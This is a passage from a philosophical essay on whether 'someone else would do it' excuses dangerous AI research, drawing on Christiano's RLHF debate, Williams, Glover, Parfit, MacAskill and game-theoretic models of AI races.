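Paul Christiano is one of the few people who have tried to quantify the effect of their own work. From 2017 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second one scores highly. He hoped it would be a first step towards controlling more powerful systems. OpenAI also later used it to help train ChatGPT, and some people who worried about AI safety told him that he had made things worse.

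In a footnote to *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano wrote that he would "wildly guess" that his work between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He added that this was in some sense a big acceleration.

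Christiano argued that companies would have adopted RLHF once it became commercially important, that simpler techniques worked nearly as well, and that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed nearly all of this. He believed that RLHF was most of the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also pointed out that the only other company to set up its own RLHF team was Anthropic, which he didn't count because it consisted largely of the same people. When Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done it without him, Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held off if Christiano had urged him to. One researcher's decision to hold back may also influence the people who would otherwise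 do the work, if they listen to each other.

Habryka thought ChatGPT as a whole had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which he estimated at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano accepted that an increase of 2 to 5 per cent was plausible and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money went disproportionately to the most ambitious projects and that a race between Google and Microsoft might have large effects.

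Christiano first objected that Habryka was giving too much credit. If ChatGPT, GPT-3, the transformer and the existence of Google each get a large share of the variation in AI investment, the shares add up to far more than the total. He later noticed that this was partly wrong. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) do not. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion give a total variance of 100 × 10² = 10,000, or a standard deviation of only $100 billion. Many people and events can therefore each have a substantial effect without contradicting the total.

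Neither man had data that could settle the question, and Christiano was judging his own career. His estimate is more useful than Hinton's because he explained how he reached it and let a critic challenge each step. The midpoints of his and Habryka's ranges differed by a factor of only about five, a gap of weeks rather than years, even though Habryka was much more worried about the race that ChatGPT had set off.

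Another commenter asked Christiano a harder question: if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, hadn't his work achieved nothing for safety either? A reply, apparently from Christiano, was that doing things sooner matters a lot, and is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. This is right, but it applies to harm as well as benefit. His defense requires that the work brought the safety benefits forward by more than the dangers. That is possible, because early RLHF had little commercial value, while researchers could start on follow-up work immediately. But he admitted that most of that follow-up work had not gone well with models of GPT-3's size, and that he had expected some of it to work with models about a hundred times smaller than it really needed. To that extent, the early start helped safety less than he had hoped.

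Habryka also recalled that the replacement argument had not been the main point in his earlier disputes with people who favoured RLHF research. They had told him the work might well not happen without them, and had defended it by denying that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually. People who say their work depends on them cannot argue, if it turns out to do harm, that it made no difference because someone else would have done it.

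### Testing Hinton's week or two

Hinton's "week or two" fits badly with his own recollection that perhaps a hundred people worldwide worked on such ideas twenty or forty years ago, which gave each of them a reasonable chance of finding a good one. He began in 1972, and most of the field accepted neural networks in 2012. If progress over those 40 years was proportional to the number of people working, removing one average person out of a hundred would have delayed the result by about five months. If Hinton did the work of ten average people, which many of his colleagues would consider a modest estimate, the delay would have been about four years. A two-week delay, about a thousandth of the period, is roughly what removing an average member of a field of a thousand people would cause.

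This model leaves out factors that would shorten the delay. Several people discovered *backpropagation*, the method for training neural networks that Hinton helped make famous in 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos had applied it to neural networks by the early 1980s. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by such a margin that much of the field changed course, but Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had won smaller contests with similar methods the year before. Both teams depended on cheap graphics chips, which the video-game industry would have produced whatever Hinton did. Neural networks might have arrived at about the same time even if some of the ideas had come later, as with Ada's product when it has to wait for chips.

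The delay is longer if we imagine history without certain other people. A researcher in a popular field has many potential replacements, but Hinton spent decades advocating an approach that most of his colleagues expected to fail. In 1984, Wright described it as something that "some tout as the new wave". A person who keeps working on an unpopular approach also trains the people who would otherwise replace him. Sutskever was Hinton's student, and Yann LeCun, perhaps the most obvious alternative leader of the field, had worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher. To imagine the world without Hinton, we also have to remove some of what they learned from him.

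Nobody can know how long the delay would have been, but several months to a few years seems much more likely than a fortnight. Hinton was also partly being modest, as he was objecting to journalists who credit one person with the work of many. His estimate would fit a researcher who joined the field today much better than it fits him. He told Zhao that hundreds of thousands of clever people are now looking for the next major idea, so any one person's chance of finding it is pretty small.

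### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do research should make most individual researchers easier to replace. For tasks a model does well, a company that loses an engineer can run more copies of the model instead of waiting months for a new employee to learn the job. This is already happening to some extent in the search for software flaws, which used to require scarce specialists. A researcher who resigns over the danger of the work may therefore delay it less than one who resigned a few years ago.

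The same change could make a company harder to replace. Rivals can't recruit a model as they can recruit its designers, and a developer may keep its best research system to itself. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for instance, was unreleased when Epoch listed it in May 2026. If such systems do most of the research, the people whose absence would matter are the few who decide what the systems work on and how much computing power they get, and they could not honestly call themselves replaceable.

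When progress is faster, the same lag in time also leaves a follower with a larger gap in capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute revised its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, from 8 months to 4.7. A follower four months behind can handle tasks about 70 per cent as long as the leader's if lengths double every 8 months, but only about 55 per cent as long if they double every 4.7. AISI found that open-weight models from early and mid 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months on such tasks, and a more recent one by 4 to 7 months. But if research systems speed up progress further, a rival only a few weeks behind the leader could still have a much less capable model.

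## If someone else would do it, is it then permissible?

Even if someone else would certainly do a piece of dangerous work, it does not follow that anyone may do it. The no-difference version of the replacement argument also needs the moral premise that people do no wrong when the outcome would have been just as bad without them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover pointed out in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) that someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. We don't usually think this excuses whoever takes the job, but it is surprisingly hard to say why not, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

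### George and the weapons laboratory

*Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, from God and the Good Life, reprints the best-known test case, which Williams invented. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that the work will go on anyway, and that the other candidate has no scruples and would pursue it much more zealously.

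George could therefore use either version of the argument. The laboratory will do its research whether or not he joins, and he would do less harm than his keener rival. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would easily conclude that George should take the job. To use invented numbers, suppose the laboratory's weapons would kill 1,000 people if George takes the job and 1,100 if his rival does. By accepting, George saves 100 lives and supports his family.

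Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, argued that utilitarians can't easily avoid this conclusion by looking for further effects. George would feel terrible about the job, but his distress can't change the conclusion if utilitarians ignore distress that rests on views they consider irrational. He might set a bad example, but he is too obscure for many people to follow it.

Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George. He objected to the doctrine of *negative responsibility*, that people are just as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. He illustrated his objection with a second case, in which a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty Indigenous prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim could prevent that, but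 Williams thought it misleading to say that Jim would be killing people by means of Pedro, because Pedro has his own intentions and Jim's refusal would only leave him the opportunity to act on them.

The same distinction counts against the no-difference version. If Pedro is responsible for the shooting he does, then George is responsible for the research he does, and a rival's willingness to do it does not reduce that responsibility.

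Williams's main objection concerned *integrity*, by which he meant the connection between people's actions and the commitments they have built their lives around. He thought it absurd for a utilitarian to expect George to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and to drop it because a stranger's enthusiasm for them has changed which choice has the best overall outcome. But he did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations, and he supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim.

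Glover suspected that people who refuse on such grounds are keeping their hands clean while others suffer for it. He compared them to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel tries to pull out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Williams rejected the charge of squeamishness. He argued that George's reluctance expresses a belief that the job is wrong, and that only someone who already thinks like a utilitarian would see it as just an unpleasant feeling. Glover replied that we sometimes have good reason to overrule such feelings, as does an atheist who still feels guilty about missing church. He added that we can admire people for refusing without thinking they made the right choice.

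The charge is more convincing against Jim, who would let nineteen people die in front of him. If George refuses, the most that can follow is the extra work a keener man would do in his place, and in real life he would have only the older chemist's word that this would happen. But integrity gives George a reason to refuse only because he already opposes the weapons, so a researcher who finds the work delightful and has never made a commitment against it would have no such reason.

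### A hundred bandits and ten thousand beans

An engineer at a large AI company might excuse her work by saying that she is one of thousands and contributes very little, or that the company would replace her if she left. Glover treated these as different arguments. To answer the first, he imagined a village where 100 unarmed people are about to eat lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits have moral qualms, until they realize that each plate holds 100 beans and nobody would notice the loss of one. So each bandit takes a single bean from every plate, which leaves the plates empty again. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as *Bean Counting* (Futility Closet, 2013) quotes him.

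In both raids the bandits eat 10,000 beans and 100 villagers go hungry. If an unnoticeable loss counts as zero, each bandit in the second raid has done 100 × 0 = 0 harm, and the whole raid was harmless. Glover instead proposed a *principle of divisibility*, which holds that if 100 acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. Each bandit in the second raid took a hundredth of a lunch from each of 100 people, which adds up to one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

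Derek Parfit developed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times, gradually putting that victim in severe pain. They then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines (New Statesman, 2025). The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any one victim's pain perceptibly worse. Shrader-Frechette (1987) describes Parfit's parallel example of a good deed, in which a thousand soldiers can each pour a pint of water into a cart to be shared among a thousand wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but together the soldiers can give every man a pint. Parfit concluded that an act with imperceptible effects can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do serious harm.

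These cases show that "my share is tiny" fails as a general excuse, but they don't settle whether "someone else will" fails too. If one bandit stays at home, the village keeps 100 beans. But if another bandit is waiting to take his place, the village loses those beans anyway, so his refusal prevents no loss to which the principle of divisibility could apply.

Giving everyone an equal share of the blame doesn't solve this problem, at least for people who care only about consequences. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, used an example of Parfit's in which five people together save 25 lives, although four could have saved them all. If each rescuer gets credit for five lives, the unneeded fifth person should join the rescue rather than save one other person who will otherwise die. That is plainly the wrong advice, because a share of a joint result doesn't measure what one person's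 act changed.

Parfit did condemn some people whose own acts made no difference. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman can excuse himself by pointing to the other. They killed him together, since he would have lived if neither had fired. George's case differs somewhat because his rival has not yet acted. But if the rival's willingness to do wrong excused George, any two people willing to do something terrible could excuse each other. It would also be strange for that willingness to excuse George when a second gunman's actual shot does not excuse the first.

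Glover also replied to the weapons scientist that even if someone else would do the research, taking the job may have worse consequences than refusing it, because the choice affects other things. The scientist could do something useful instead, whereas his rival might not if he lost the weapons job. Colleagues who respect the scientist may think better of weapons research if he joins it and worse of it if he refuses on principle. If he refuses, he can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

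These side effects are larger for prominent people. Glover thought it could matter a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell refused to go along with others, and the same might be true of Hinton. But Glover admitted that the side effects don't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, who is in nearly the same situation as George, might do more good by taking the job.

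### A small chance of a large difference

Kagan argued that many people who think they make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. He imagined a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers it. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm, which is one chicken on average.

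More generally, suppose *n* people each do something, with a total benefit of *g* and a total harm of *B*, and one act, nobody knows whose, triggers all the harm. Each act then has an expected value of

*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*.

The expected value of one person's acting is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total benefit. Being part of a larger crowd doesn't excuse anyone, because it reduces each person's share of the benefit as well as their chance of triggering the harm.

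The same reasoning applies to George, because "someone else will" is a prediction and could be wrong. The rival might fail a security check or get a better offer. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the post stays empty and the weapons never appear, refusing leads to 0.9 × 1,100 = 990 expected deaths, compared with 1,000 if George accepts. This small doubt is enough to change the utilitarian's advice from accepting to refusing. If the rival is no keener than George, any doubt gives George some reason to refuse, although his family's needs might outweigh that reason if the doubt is very small.

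Julia Nefsky questioned whether Kagan's reply covers every case of collective harm. Parfit's torturers are a hard case because no single turn of a switch seems to change how anyone feels. Kagan thought that at some point one more turn must make a difference that the victim could report, and that the torturers don't know where that point is. Nefsky argued in 2011 that there need not be such a point, because "in worse pain" may have no sharp boundary. A man can go bald one hair at a time without any one hair making him bald. She has since argued that people can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, and that this may give them a reason to act.

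Consequentialists have not conceded the point. Philosophy, et cetera's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the view that cases in which one person's contribution supposedly makes no difference are always misdescribed. Either many contributions make very small differences or a few make large ones, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

Mark Budolfson's objection matters more for careers, because it applies even where the thresholds are sharp. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argued against Kagan that an individual's expected effect can be far smaller than the average effect. Real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, so a shopper may have good reason to think buying one chicken won't change the order. An AI company with a long queue of excellent applicants has the same kind of slack. An engineer there can't assume that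 her chance of slowing the company equals her share of its work, or that it is zero, though she probably knows better than most how hard her job was to fill.

### Taking part

Kagan and the people he criticised both asked what difference one person makes. Christopher Kutz thought this was often the wrong question. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz began with the ordinary assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. If both are true, a large group can do something terrible for which nobody is accountable.

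Kutz's main example in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), was the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he considered inhumane and strategically worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz held that each airman was accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in the collective act that caused it. If he is right, George becomes accountable for what the laboratory does when he deliberately joins its work, whether or not a rival would have taken the job.

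The legal philosopher John Gardner disagreed about causation. He held that accomplices do make a difference, through the person they help. A man who hands a burglar a ladder has affected the burglary, even if the burglar could have borrowed another. Like Kutz, Gardner gave a reason for blaming helpers that applies even when someone else would have helped.

Kutz's reply to the no-difference version is the most direct, but it doesn't show that taking part is always wrong. People can be accountable for something and still be justified in doing it, as Jim would be if he shot one prisoner to save nineteen. It is also unclear how much people must share a group's purpose to be accountable for what it does. A cook at an AI company may not intend to help build AI. A safety researcher there can't so easily claim to be separate from the company's main work, because she needs its most powerful models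 for her research and her results help the company sell them.

### MacAskill's argument about careers

The philosopher William MacAskill based career advice on replaceability. He co-founded effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, somebody almost as good would take it and save nine. By taking it, she would save only one extra life a week. She could instead take a highly paid job and give most of her salary away. Whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have kept the money, so nearly all the good her donations do is due to her.

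MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as effective as the one she would have joined. Half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. Her donations would therefore do 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good as her working at the charity herself.

He then asked whether Sophie should take a well-paid job that does harm, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. Suppose her donations do *D* units of good, her work does *H* units of harm, and a replacement, who would take the job with probability *p*, would do *R* units of harm. Compared with leaving the job alone, the expected effect of taking it is

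*D* − *H* + *p* × *R*.

With invented values of *D* = 30 and *H* = *R* = 100, the effect is +30 if a replacement is certain, zero if *p* is 70 per cent and −20 if *p* is 50 per cent. So a generous person can do net harm if she slightly overestimates the chance of a replacement.

The calculation also leaves out what the other candidate does after missing out on the job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that each appointment starts a chain, because the disappointed candidate takes another job and displaces someone else. For a charity, this can add to the good that Sophie does. But it could weaken George's case for taking the job, because his zealous rival may join another weapons laboratory.

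MacAskill did not think a net benefit always justifies harm. He accepted that it is wrong to kill one person to give her organs to five others. He thought a harmful job could be different if it left nobody worse off, as when Sophie's employer would emit just as much carbon dioxide without her, or if the harm was an unintended side effect of a much greater good. A slightly greater good would not be enough, since he thought it wrong to cause 100 civilian deaths, even as a side effect, to save 101 other people. He also excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, partly because a decent person could hardly do the job and partly because the moral reasons against it are so strong.

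MacAskill supported his case with two historical examples. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked at a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thought he showed more integrity by staying than he would have shown by leaving. He also argued that George's objection doesn't apply to many graduates, because they haven't yet formed deep commitments that a job could violate.

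Critics of this advice doubted that people would add up the harm honestly. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog observed that donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share that responsibility with colleagues. It quoted a critic named Allen, who claimed more than thirty years' experience on Wall Street and said the people who turned mortgages into securities would have to give away "more than they have ever made" to undo the damage.

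The effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd had founded, also retreated from its earlier emphasis on the argument in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). It warned that people need detailed analysis to support a claim that they have little impact because they are replaceable, and suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It also noted that people who are especially well suited to a job are probably not very replaceable. So gifted AI researchers, who have the most influence, have the weakest claim to the excuse that someone else would do their work.

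In 2017 MacAskill and Todd advised that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gone into finance to earn money for charity after meeting MacAskill, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The replaceability argument did not justify fraud, and one case doesn't show how often such careers go wrong. But MacAskill had suggested that people could protect themselves from corruption by publicly declaring that they intended to give, and Bankman-Fried had done that.

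### Safer hands

George, Schindler and the founders of a careful AI company all claim that the world is better off with them in the job than with someone else. For an AI company, this argument has four requirements.

1. *The company really is more careful than whoever would take its place.* The right comparison is with the developer that would probably lead without it, which may be an average one and need not be the most reckless in the industry.
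2. *Its entry does not speed up the work, or make its rivals careless, by enough to cancel the benefit.* This depends on how the rivals respond.
3. *Its good influence lasts until the dangerous systems arrive.* A cautious founder achieves little if investors have changed the company's priorities by then, or if the founder has changed.
4. *It would notice if any of this were false.* The people who judge whether the company is careful enough to exist have salaries, reputations and much-loved research that depend on the answer.

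A founder can be fairly confident of each point and still have a weak case. If she gives each of the first three a 70 per cent chance, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). If one fails, the company may do more harm than if it had stayed out. The fourth requirement is a check on the other three, and people can't reliably perform it on themselves. An outside body that could make the company stop would help, as would the founders stating publicly, in advance, what evidence would persuade them to close it.

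Schindler's example supports such companies less than it seems to. He was a better factory owner than his replacement would have been because he deliberately ran his factories badly. George would likewise reduce the harm by working less zealously. But a frontier developer has to be very good at the dangerous work, or it loses its place at the frontier and its influence over other developers. It therefore reduces harm only if its safety research, restraint or political influence outweighs the extra capability it creates. The founders also can't be certain what would happen if they refused, whereas the captain told Jim exactly how many people would die.

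People who use the safer-hands version to justify their own work often reject it when others use it. In Glover's day, the British government's defenders used a replacement argument to justify selling arms to South Africa. A careful virologist could use the safer-hands version to justify making a lethal virus before someone careless does, and a humane man could use it to justify becoming a torturer. He might even be right that his prisoners would suffer less. Rival AI companies can each use it against the others, as Altman did against Google, and each can sincerely believe it is the most careful, though at most one of them is right.

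A defender of AI development could reply that torture is wrong in itself and a lethal virus has few benefits, whereas AI might cure diseases. That difference is real, but it means much of the justification rests on the expected benefits, and the defender has to show that they are worth the risk. "Someone else will" cannot show this, because it would apply equally well to the virus.

### What the main moral views allow

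Consequentialists are the most sympathetic to both versions. They must allow work that leaves the outcome no worse, and may require it if the salary would do some good. If a careful company lowers the total risk, they should want it to exist. But they also have to count any delay a refusal would cause, the chance that no replacement comes, the example set for colleagues, and the best other use of the same talent. A safety-minded engineer who joins a frontier developer should therefore compare that choice with everything else she could do about AI safety, not only with letting someone worse take the job.

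*Rule consequentialists* ask which rules would have the best results if people generally followed them. They would probably reject a rule that permitted harmful work whenever a replacement was available, because it would excuse everyone willing to do the work. Glover was unimpressed by this approach. He cited David Lyons's argument that if we describe the act fully, including the equally qualified person who would otherwise accept the job, "what if everyone did that?" has the same answer as "what happens if I do it?" Leaving out such facts may lead to dangerous advice, such as telling a country to disarm without considering whether its enemies will.

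People who believe in strict duties, including followers of Immanuel Kant, deny that wronging someone becomes permissible because a rival would do it. They would forbid George to help make weapons intended for murder, however keen the other candidate was. Their position on AI is less clear because a developer doesn't intend a catastrophe, and they disagree among themselves about how much risk people may impose on others for a benefit. Glover also complained that absolute prohibitions tend to multiply, with no obvious principle for deciding which acts to prohibit.

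On Williams's view of integrity, George may refuse the job without first proving that his refusal will help anyone. This view demands less of researchers who feel no conflict. It counts against those who say that AI may kill everyone and that preventing this is the purpose of their lives, but build it anyway, unless, like Engels, they have good reason to believe that the job serves the commitment it appears to conflict with. Kutz would hold all these researchers accountable for what their company does, whatever their private reservations.

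A further test is whether a person could justify the work to everyone it puts at risk. MacAskill used a version of it for Sophie. He thought the world's poorest people, if well informed, would all ask her to take the petrochemical job, because they might gain from her donations and would lose nothing. A careful AI company could pass the same test if it lowered everyone's risk. But if its entry also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, the people exposed to them earlier have a reason to object, even if there is a worse company.

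## What happens when everyone reasons this way?

If every developer builds a dangerous technology because it expects the others to, each may be right about the others, yet all of them may end up worse off than if they had all held back. Sometimes the expectation is correct only because they all share it. In other cases, each would build even if it expected the others to hold back, so trust alone would not stop them.

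### When "they will build it" makes itself true

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to build a dangerous AI system or hold back, and neither knows what the other will do. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each developer, counting money, safety and anything else that developer cares about.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 7 |
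| A builds | A 7, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Both developers do best if both hold back, but a developer that holds back alone does worst of all. Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. A can expect a score of 10*q* from holding back and 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 3*q*, from building. Holding back is therefore better if

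10*q* > 4 + 3*q*, or *q* > 4/7 (about 57 per cent).

If each developer is 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back, both hold back and score 10. If a rumour lowers their confidence to 50 per cent, both build and score 4. Each can then correctly point to the other as proof that somebody else would have built the system anyway, but each built it only because it expected the other to.

The second table changes one number, the score of a lone builder, from 7 to 12.

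| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A builds | A 12, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A now expects 4 + 8*q* from building, which is more than the 10*q* it expects from holding back, whatever *q* is. Each developer would build even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so the belief that "they will build it" is true but isn't why either one builds. Both score 4, when they could have scored 10 by holding back.

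The way to stop AI developers from building depends on which game they are in. In a stag hunt, they only need reassurance. A promise to stop if the others stop, which is the idea behind several proposals for company pauses, could be enough if the others believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would break such a promise unless it faced a penalty. A fine of 3 points for building alone would lower the lone builder's score to 9 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, though each developer would then need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other would stop before stopping itself.

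The answer depends on what a developer gains by being the only one to build. A score of 7 is plausible if an AI disaster would also hit the company that caused it and if being first brings no lasting advantage. A score of 12 is plausible if the first developer would gain enormous wealth or power and could keep the system under control. Hinton pointed to both the rivalry and the shared danger in his conversation with Zhao. Developers who disagree about the danger may also face different payoffs. If B is confident enough about safety to build regardless of what A does, A has to build too, however worried it is.

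Trust is also harder when there are more developers. Suppose A has five rivals who decide independently, and restraint is worthwhile only if all of them hold back. A must then think each rival is about 89 per cent likely to hold back before the chance that all five do reaches 4/7.

### A race in which everyone would rather be careful

Developers can also build with more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which every team wants to avoid disaster but can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The model has five ingredients:

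- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. A high µ means that ability matters much more than risk-taking.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- The last ingredient is information. Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

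Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams have the same safety level and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams go on cutting their precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

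*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

(If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety.) The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table applies the formulas for all three kinds of information to a race where µ is 1.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
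| Teams know nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Teams know only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Teams know everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely here because each has a smaller chance of winning without cutting corners, and so has less to lose by cutting them. Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. More surprisingly, information about the teams' positions can also raise it. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and a leading team that can see a rival close behind has to cut them to stay in front. Teams that know nothing about their position all take the same moderate precautions.

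Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The model shows how much an extra team adds to the danger, a step that people who make the safer-hands version of the argument usually leave out. In the top row, with enmity at 1, a third team that is exactly as careful as the first two raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent by entering. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of µ and *e*. Armstrong and colleagues also left out regulators and any safety research that one team might share with the rest. Sharing such research is how Anthropic hopes to do more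 good than harm.

### One mistake in twenty

People can take a dangerous step too often even when nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013; final version 2016) considers groups whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. It shows that if each member follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group.

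Suppose 20 well-meaning people could each release an AI model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them releases the model is about 64 per cent. With 100 people, it would be more than 99 per cent.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions. The bidder who values the item most wins, and so may well have paid too much. Likewise, among people who considered founding an AI company, those who went ahead tend to be the ones who thought most highly of the benefits or of their own caution, which is a reason for them to trust their estimates less.

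The 64 per cent figure assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all 20 rely on the same faulty safety test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release is closer to 5 per cent. AI researchers read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so the figure for them is probably in between.

The replacement argument can make the curse worse. On average, 19 of the 20 people correctly think the model is too dangerous to release. If they learn that somebody will probably release it anyway, some of them may decide that they might as well do it first. One person's mistake, or even the expectation of one, then leads people who had judged the danger correctly to release the model themselves.

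Bostrom and colleagues proposed a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone in these situations. The EA Forum, an effective altruism website, lists three ways to follow it. Members of a group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, discuss the step before taking it, or make a habit of deferring to the others. Connor Leahy discussed his copy of GPT-2 with others before deciding to withhold it. A vote would be even more effective than discussion, because the chance that a majority of the 20 would wrongly judge the model safe is less than one in a billion.

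Requiring a majority to agree also blocks good steps that most people misjudge. Suppose the model would do a lot of good, but each person has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising this. Somebody will almost certainly release it if anyone can, but the chance falls to under 2 per cent if a majority has to agree. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. Scientists and dissidents have often done good by ignoring a mistaken majority. The principle therefore makes most sense for steps that could do great harm and that nobody can reverse, because a group that wrongly waits can still act later.

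### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a race similar to the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, as companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. From the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

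Whoever was in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But each Unsafe choice increased the winner's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

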